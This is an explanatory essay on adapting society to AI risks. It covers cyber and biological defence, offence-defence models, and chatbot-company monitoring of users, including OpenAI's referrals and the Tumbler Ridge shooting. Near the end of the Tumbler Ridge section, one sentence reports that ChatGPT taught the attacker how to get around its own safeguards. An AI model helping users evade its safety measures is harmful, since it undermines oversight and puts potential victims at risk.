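*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes restricting AI, which changes what it can do or who can get it, from adapting to it, which changes the rest of society so that the same AI, in the same hands, does less harm. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

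Harm from AI usually follows a sequence. A developer creates a capability, people get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, something goes wrong, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can reduce the harm at the last three stages:

- Avoidance makes dangerous use less common, by making it harder or more costly to the user.
- Defence makes dangerous use less likely to succeed.
- Remedy reduces the damage after it has succeeded.

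Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing personal emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The criminal hopes someone will give away a password, and plans to sell the company's secrets to a foreign government.

1. To avoid the attack, the company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find. The threat of prosecution may also put some criminals off.
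2. To defend against it, the company trains staff to recognise such emails and installs software that flags them. Only a few people can open the most sensitive files, and they need a colleague's approval.
3. To remedy it, the company keeps some false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what it has bought. The government can also discourage engineers from going to work for the buyer, because the documents may be hard to use without their know-how.

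Expected damage is the number of attempts × the chance that each succeeds × the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs £500,000. The expected damage is then £10 million a year. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve one of those numbers, it falls to £1.25 million, even though no single measure is very effective.

How much a remedy can restore depends on the harm, since a company can recover from a theft but nobody can bring back people killed by a virus.

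### Computer security as public health

Organisations have traditionally focused on protecting their own computer systems, but their security also depends on computers that other people own. A criminal who takes over a badly protected home computer can use it to attack a bank, and the computer's owner may notice nothing worse than a slow connection. The owner has little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the bank.

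Mulligan and Schneider (2011), in *Doctrine for Cybersecurity*, reviewed three earlier approaches and judged that none had worked. Prevention means building systems without flaws, which nobody has managed for anything as large as an operating system. Risk management leaves each organisation to weigh its own likely losses but not its neighbours'. Deterrence through accountability requires identifying and punishing attackers, but many are abroad or untraceable.

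They proposed treating security as a public good, like the control of infectious disease. A companion article, *A Doctrinal Thesis* (Schneider and Mulligan, 2011), gave this approach two goals, producing security and managing the insecurity that remains. A software patch works somewhat like a vaccination, because a protected computer can't pass an infection on. An internet provider that disconnects an infected computer imposes a quarantine. This protects other people but cuts off an owner who has done nothing wrong and may need the connection to reach a doctor, so the approach has to balance individual rights against public welfare.

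Public health also depends on counting cases. John Snow traced London's cholera outbreak of 1854 to a single water pump by marking each death on a map. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) complain in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* that computer security still has no equivalent way of counting. Nobody knows how many data breaches happened last year, because organisations define them differently and many go unreported. Specialists don't agree on whether the population to count is people, devices or networks. Meanwhile, attackers learn what works by trying their methods on many targets.

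Dykstra and Yurcik want a national system to collect this information and test which precautions work. They point out one advantage over medicine, which is that technicians can wipe an infected computer and start it again.

### The worm years

By the early 2000s, self-copying programs like the Morris worm of 1988 could do far more damage because the internet was much larger and most computers on it ran Microsoft software with the same flaws.

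| Worm | Released | How long a patch had been available | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 2001 | About a month | About 359,000 |
| Slammer | January 2003 | Six months | About 75,000 |
| Blaster | August 2003 | Under four weeks | At least 8 million |
| Sasser | April 2004 | 17 days | Hundreds of thousands, perhaps over a million |

Slammer infected the fewest machines but was the fastest. At first the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached about 90 per cent of the machines it could infect. The traffic put thousands of Bank of America cash machines out of action and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. It also disabled a safety monitoring system at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already shut down. Slammer picked internet addresses at random,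 so its author chose none of these targets and would not have appeared on a list of groups that might want to attack a nuclear plant.

Estimates of the total damage are rough because they are largely guesses about lost working time. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost of worms like Sasser in the billions of dollars. A German teenager wrote Sasser, so the damage had little to do with the attacker's resources.

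In all four cases a patch already existed, but too few people had installed it. In 2002 Microsoft halted most work on Windows for about two months to train its engineers in security and search the code for flaws. In 2004 it released a large free update, Windows XP Service Pack 2, which turned on a firewall by default and urged owners to accept automatic updates. The firewall blocked the connections that Blaster and Sasser used, so it protected even people who never installed the patches.

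Kapoor and Narayanan also credit bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report flaws. Mozilla began offering $500 for a serious flaw in 2004. Microsoft had no regular programme until 2013, so bounties can't explain much of the decline in Windows worms, though they have improved software since then.

Large worms also declined because criminals found that they could make money from infected computers, and an infection that went unnoticed was worth more to them than one that drew attention. Large worms still appeared occasionally, such as Conficker in 2008 and WannaCry in 2017. Resilience made this kind of attack much rarer, and some attackers turned to other kinds.

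Automatic updates also created a new weakness, because a malicious or faulty update can spread to millions of machines as quickly as a repair. In 2020 customers of the software company SolarWinds learned that spies had hidden malicious code in one of its updates, which up to 18,000 of them had installed. In July 2024, with no attacker involved, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most users are still much safer with automatic updates than without them.

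### When both sides invest more

The offence–defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, for example how much each has to spend to achieve its goals. People use the term in several senses, including how tempting it is to attack and how much damage an attack does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that deciding which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the aim is to help defenders either way.

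It is more useful to know how the balance between attack and defence will change. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and attacks on software. In each case, more investment by both sides helped the attacker when investment was low and the defender once it was high enough.

A simplified example shows how this can happen with software. A program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker has found it and the defender hasn't, which has a chance of p × (1 − p). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is:

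1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can get in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When attackers and defenders are both bad at searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better searching mainly helps the attackers. Once both search well, defenders have already fixed nearly everything attackers find. AI that makes searching easier for everyone could therefore cause a dangerous period followed by a safer one.

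But the defender has to fix the flaws as well as find them. If both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws and the defender repairs only half of those it finds, the attacker's chance of getting in is 99.9 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if the defender repairs them all. Open-source software already has a backlog of unrepaired flaws, so this possibility is worth taking seriously. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that companies benefit from a balance that favours defenders only if they invest in defence.

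Extra investment may also work against the defender. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers whose AI strengthens their attacks and also wears down existing defences. It uses a ratio, R:

R = effect of one more unit of attacking AI ÷ effect of one more unit of defensive AI

If R is below 1, an extra unit helps the defender more than the attacker. As the defender builds more AI defences, attacks that undermine them become more effective, so R rises and may pass 1. The same money may then buy defenders less of an advantage, though this doesn't mean they should spend less. The results of these models depend on their assumptions, and nobody has enough data on real attacks to choose between the models.

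### Slowing a disease

When a worm infects computers, their makers can send a fix over the internet, but they can't do the same for people infected by a virus. Kevin Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) sets out a plan for a world in which thousands of people could start a pandemic.

The "delay" part of Esvelt's plan still relies on denial, but only to keep the means of an attack out of reach until defences are ready. Besides screening DNA orders, he wants a treaty against experiments that identify which viruses could cause a pandemic, since publishing the genome of one such virus would let many skilled people make it.

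"Detect" means noticing a new disease early. An ordinary test looks for one known germ, so it will miss a new one. Esvelt proposes untargeted sequencing, in which laboratories read all the genetic material in samples such as sewage and look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. This could find an unknown engineered virus, even one that spreads for years before making people ill, as HIV does.

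"Defend" means preventing infection. Governments usually rely more on vaccines, and Esvelt notes that over two-thirds of the money requested for an American pandemic plan was for biomedicine. Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome, but testing, making and distributing it take much longer. The United States and other G7 countries aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days, but the omicron variant of Covid-19 infected about a quarter of Americans within 100 days of being sequenced. An attacker could make a virus even harder to stop by releasing it in several airports at once or altering it to resist known vaccines.

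Esvelt would give protective equipment first to the people who keep society running. Workers in food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing make up just over 10 per cent of the American population. If they trust their equipment enough to go to work, everyone else can stay at home for a while without running out of food or power. He has in mind a comfortable mask with a battery-powered supply of clean air, which would still protect someone who wore it badly. Nobody had yet developed a cheap enough version when he wrote.

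Cleaner indoor air would protect people who take no precautions at all. If each infected person infects R₀ others on average, and cleaner air blocks a share b of those infections, the new average is:

R = R₀ × (1 − b)

An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. For a disease with an R₀ of 3, blocking 70 per cent of infections brings R down to 0.9. Measles has an R₀ of about 15, so getting R below 1 would require blocking more than 93 per cent of infections.

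Ventilation and filters can do part of this. Airliners replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, but matching that in an office is expensive and often noisy. Esvelt is more hopeful about far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 230 nanometres. It kills germs in the air and on surfaces but is absorbed by the outermost layers of the skin and eyes, so lamps might safely run in occupied rooms. The early safety studies were encouraging but few. Esvelt acknowledged that no one had tested its effect on the spread of disease among people, and that existing lamps would probably fail against something as contagious as measles, which can pass between two people in conversation.

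### Can defenders organise in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor made a general case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people can't reliably predict which AI risks will materialise, so governments should prefer measures that help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They are more cautious about encouraging open models. Doing so spreads defensive tools widely but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

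Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, programs have been freely available that search for software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders used the same programs as attackers but had better access to the systems they were testing, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down leading shopping websites.

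Amodei thinks computer security may well go this way if people invest enough, but he expects much less from defence in biology. A virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across a whole population. Unless they do so extremely quickly, much of the damage will already be done. He supports the same kinds of biological defence as Esvelt, but until they improve he would rely mainly on safeguards that prevent attacks.

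The speed of the spread can't be the whole explanation, because Slammer spread much faster than any biological virus and computer security still improved. Nobody could have organised a response in the ten minutes Slammer took to spread. Work that engineers had done beforehand, such as turning on the firewall, helped against later worms. Clean air is the closest biological equivalent, since a lamp or filter that is already running needs no decision from anyone when an attack comes.

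Amodei's objection is therefore strong against vaccines and contact tracing. It is weaker against defences that are in place before an attack, but few of those exist. Microsoft could change the settings on millions of computers with one update, while cleaning a country's indoor air would require a vast number of landlords, schools and employers to cooperate. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mostly recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures are sensible but wouldn't protect people once a virus is spreading.

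### Untested measures and missing money

Bengio and colleagues conclude that efforts to build resilience to AI are "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against harm involving AI. Resilience in one place can also depend on preparations elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work.

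Resilience is underfunded partly because whoever pays for it gets only some of the benefit. Suppose cleaner air in an office costs £10,000 a year, saves the employer £6,000 in sick leave, and saves £9,000 for the families and fellow passengers whom the staff would have infected. Society would gain £5,000, but the employer would lose £4,000, so it probably wouldn't pay for the cleaner air.

Esvelt hoped that employers would pay for the lamps anyway, because common infections cost the United States about $2,000 per worker in 2017. The lamps available when he wrote cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres. If ten people work in that space, their infections cost about $20,000 a year, so even at the lower price the lamps would have to prevent half of those losses to break even. Lamps at work can't prevent the colds people catch at home or on the bus. Cheaper lamps or a public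 subsidy could make them worthwhile for employers.

Governments could make up the difference, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that resilience requires legislators to pass laws and provide funds, agencies to cooperate, and someone to help schools, hospitals and small firms use the results. They think American government has become bad at this kind of routine work. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, since a president can do it alone and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Success can also make people complacent. Dykstra and Yurcik describe how falling deaths from infectious disease led to less investment in controlling it, which contributed to the return of tuberculosis in the 1980s.

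The sums committed to AI resilience are mostly small. Bengio and colleagues list a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, up to £4 million in grants from Britain's AI Security Institute, $50 million from OpenAI for causes such as AI literacy, and $10 million from Anthropic for research on AI's economic effects. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes this covers. By comparison, pledges for OpenAI's Stargate project alone come to $500 billion over four years for data centres and other infrastructure.

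Biological defence has had larger budgets, but they are vulnerable to politics. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million in total. Scientists can design mRNA vaccines faster than any other kind.

Governments can attract private money in several ways. They can promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, such as Esvelt's mask, which gives companies a reason to develop it. They can also require better security in anything they buy, or make companies liable for more of the harm their products cause. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that about 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. No comparable figure exists for AI, and calculating one would require agreement on which projects count.

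## Monitoring the whole population of users

Clean air and automatic updates protect people without anyone having to find the attacker. Where no such defence exists, preventing the harm means stopping the attacker in time. If the attacker could be any of a billion users, and nothing identifies them beforehand, someone has to monitor all of those users. This monitoring continues for as long as people use the technology, whereas a DNA company checks a customer when an order comes in.

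### Preventive policing

Bostrom uses the term "preventive policing" for a state's ability to stop people before they break the law. He thinks that if individuals could easily cause mass destruction, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. Punishment after an attack would come too late, and the threat of it would not deter the apocalyptic residual.

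Whether monitoring everyone could work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and how much they resemble legal activities. A secret uranium plant takes years to construct and needs a large building. If people could make nuclear weapons from glass, metal and a battery, someone handling those materials might just be repairing a lamp.

Bostrom illustrates the extreme case with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell:

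1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing.
3. If something looks suspicious, an official watches and listens. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them.
4. The official can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

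Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money, because many ordinary crimes would almost disappear.

Bostrom does not recommend building a system to monitor everyone. He warns that it could protect a despotic government from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who felt that everything they did was being recorded might also become more guarded and conventional. He says little about these dangers because he considers them well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh them.

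His argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes. But a camera that can recognise bomb-making can also record who attends a union meeting, so the law and the people running the system would have to limit its use to those acts. Some technologies might also leave no time to build the system after they are discovered, so people would have to accept it before they had seen the danger.

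### When the state protects privacy

In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum argue that when private people can do great harm to one another, a state too weak to stop them leaves everyone less free. They therefore dispute the common idea that every gain in state power is a loss of liberty. One of their cases is Luis Mijangos, a Californian who broke into more than 100 computers, stole intimate pictures and used them to blackmail women and girls. He could also watch some of his victims through their webcams. The victims lost their privacy to a man working from home, and to stop him, the FBI needed the power to trace him through computer records.

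A government that reads everyone's messages to catch an attacker who invades people's privacy may take away more privacy than the attacker did, so surveillance can protect privacy only where laws and courts restrain the state. Wittes and Blum therefore assign much of the work of preventing attacks to intermediaries, the companies whose products and services an attacker has to use. A government can make these companies liable for careless security or require them to notice and report misuse.

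Banks already monitor their customers' payments and must report transactions that look like money laundering. American financial companies filed about 4.6 million such reports in 2023. This system separates the power to watch people from the power to punish them, because the police, who can make arrests, don't see most payments. The separation protects people less if companies report so much that the police end up with nearly everything.

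### A million false alarms

Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others:

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one alarm in 10,100 is true, even though the detector is far more accurate than most real ones. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, because dangerous users are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces many more false alarms than true ones.

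A company can improve the result by checking flagged accounts in stages. Suppose a more capable AI model reads the full history of each flagged account, and trained staff then review the accounts it passes on. Each stage keeps 90 per cent of the dangerous users and clears 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

| After this stage | Dangerous users left | Harmless users left | Share who are dangerous |
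|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked | 100 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| First detector | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,100 |
| More capable model | 89 | 10,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Trained staff | 80 | 100 | 4 in 9 |

The police now receive 180 names instead of a million, and nearly half are correct. If staff spend half an hour on each case, the 10,000 cases that reach them are a year's work for about three people. Without the middle stage, staff would have to review a million cases, which is a year's work for about 300 people.

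These figures assume that each stage's mistakes are independent of the others'. But the software, the better model and a tired reviewer may all flag a thriller writer's questions about poison for the same reason. If staff cleared only 90 per cent of the harmless users who reached them, 1,000 would still be referred, and the share of correct referrals would fall to about 7 per cent.

Staged review also misses 20 of the 100 attackers. Stopping the other 80 would be a great success if they were planning ordinary murders. But in the survival model's example, where 180,000 people are able to end civilisation, stopping 80 per cent of attacks would lengthen the median survival time only from 3.9 years to about 19.

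Watching fewer people reduces false alarms, even without a better detector. Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some biological laboratories, which would be much less intrusive than watching everyone. Applied to those 180,000 scientists, the first detector would produce only 180 false alarms. This approach works only until members of the public can get the dangerous skill from an AI model, because the people who have it then no longer belong to an identifiable profession.

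The share of alarms that are true also rises when the detector looks for a more common kind of harm. If a billion users committed murder at the world's average rate, they would commit more than 50,000 murders a year. If every killer revealed the plan to a chatbot, about 5 per cent of the first detector's alarms would be true. Most killers don't reveal their plans this way, so the real share would be much lower.

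### How OpenAI monitors ChatGPT

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the staged review that OpenAI already uses. Automated systems look for signs of misuse in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If investigators find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company tells the police. Banned users can appeal.

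The company made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). That is roughly one referral for every six million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI did not say how many accounts its systems had flagged, how many referrals led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Outsiders therefore can't work out either error rate in the calculation above.

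Reports of child abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, although OpenAI says one user or image can lead to several reports. American law requires companies to report this material when they find it. Software can recognise a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list, but no such list exists for plans to hurt someone. Chatbot companies also had no clear legal duty to report planned violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026).

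Governments also ask for data themselves. OpenAI received 794 requests in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months.

One referral concerned a 25-year-old Florida man who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. The woman told officers that he had been harassing her. He pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other charges, and received eight years' probation. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he had also claimed to have bought several guns, which his lawyer denied. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but the referral helped to stop the harassment.

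The second case is less clear. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI's information reached Brazil through the FBI, and the authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. He denies the charges. His lawyer objects that investigators received only the farmer's messages. The Florida police also lacked ChatGPT's replies, which could show whether a user was writing fiction or whether the chatbot had encouraged him.

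### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, confirmed that software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that staff then reviewed it. Staff closed the account for breaking the company's rules but did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

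The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and that some had wanted to alert the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* repeats this report, though Edelson is a law firm representing people who are suing the company. If the report is right, the software and the first stage of human review worked as intended, and the failure came at the last stage, when someone had to decide how much evidence justified calling the police.

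The ban may have made her harder to monitor. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had published her name. A company that bans a worrying user without telling anyone can no longer monitor that user, and the ban does not remove any plans the user had.

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police might have visited her and found grounds to act, or found nothing they could use. Her account is also easy to pick out in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025, so nobody outside the company can judge how many harmless people the police would have visited under a referral rule loose enough to include her.

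OpenAI has since changed its rules several times:

- Some months before O'Leary wrote, it had stopped expecting users to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before it would refer them. She said it would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025.
- On 26 February 2026 it promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive its software should be.
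- Since July it has told parents with linked accounts if it closes a teenager's account over violence, as Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports.
- On 30 October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations fixated on violence, and would give all users less detail about past mass attacks. It also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

O'Leary did not mention any effort to recheck earlier bans against the looser criteria. If the company had done this as soon as the rules changed, it could have found the Tumbler Ridge account before the attack. The check would also have taken little work, because staff had already read those accounts once.

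Review capacity may limit what better rules can achieve. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Users can also adapt. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist found ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards.

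The company now has strong reasons to refer more people to the police. In September it faced 30 new lawsuits over the shooting (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Failing to report a killer can lead to lawsuits, headlines and a public apology from the chief executive, while a harmless person visited by the police usually has no effective way to complain. Publishing error rates would help balance this pressure, but OpenAI has not promised to include any in its new reports. It is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

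### Abuse and resentment

A government can use the same tools against its critics. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister and to edit reports on other covert operations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) adds that OpenAI saw signs of a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI's monitoring exposed this abuse, but if the Chinese government had controlled the chatbot, it could have read dissidents' messages.

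Companies can also use conversations for purposes that have little to do with safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' messages, some of them very personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may be less willing to tell a chatbot about them if a stranger might read the conversation, and may therefore miss advice to see a doctor.

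Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. People who feel that the state treats them as suspects may come to hate it, and Kaczynski, the Unabomber, justified his bombs as resistance to a technological society that took away freedom. The evidence for a large effect is thin. Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq surveyed 300 Muslim Americans in New York and found that those who thought the police behaved unfairly were less willing to help them fight terrorism. Such reluctance is much less serious than joining a terrorist group, but it matters because relatives and neighbours often notice a plot first. For years the city's police ran a unit that mapped Muslim neighbourhoods, and a senior officer testified in 2012 that its reports had produced no leads since at least 2006.

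Resentment would have to be very strong to outweigh the benefit of an effective system. If monitoring stops 80 of every 100 attackers, it does more harm than good only if it makes the number of would-be attackers more than five times as large. A system that stops 10 in 100 would do more harm than good if it increased their number by more than a ninth.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen shares the usual horror of ubiquitous surveillance, and mentions the Stasi and the KGB, but he doesn't want to dismiss Bostrom's proposal by reflex. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free and private as they are now. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards where not.

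He is encouraged by how little harm some existing surveillance seems to have done. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical East German, yet serious abuses appear to be rare. He doesn't consider technology companies or the National Security Agency models to follow, but he wants to know why they haven't behaved much worse. One obvious answer is that Apple can't imprison him and would lose customers if it betrayed them, but these limits would offer little protection if a government took over its data.

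Nielsen thinks surveillance systems could be improved, because the designers of most of them have faced little outside oversight or competition and have rarely divided the work among groups with different motives. A plan that Apple announced in 2021 had some of the features he wants. Before uploading photographs to Apple's online storage, iPhones would have compared them with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. The list would have included only images supplied by child-protection groups in at least two countries, and Apple's staff could not have seen anything until an account had about 30 matches. Critics objected that a government could still force Apple to look for other pictures, such as protest posters, and the company abandoned the plan in 2022.

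Apple's problem was relatively easy because its system only had to check whether a photograph matched a known image. A system that looked for new plans to kill people would have to interpret meaning, and correct interpretation is much harder to guarantee. Nielsen has proposed a goal for researchers but has not yet offered a design.

### Models that no company can watch

Even perfect monitoring of ChatGPT would miss someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. If half of the 100 attackers in the earlier example did this, staged review would find about 40 of them instead of 80, and the company would still have to monitor a billion innocent users. Companies that rent out powerful computers could notice some misuse of the largest models, but not of a smaller model running on a laptop, and smaller models catch up with today's best within about a year.

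Many people won't bother to switch away from monitored services. The Tumbler Ridge attacker returned to the service that had banned her, and the man in Florida kept confiding in ChatGPT for two months. Company monitoring can therefore keep catching impulsive or lonely people who want someone to talk to. It is least likely to catch a careful attacker who plans for months, and a biological attack would probably require that kind of attacker. To find that person, a government would have to monitor what people do on their own computers and in their own homes, which would be closer to the surveillance Bostrom illustrates with his freedom tag.
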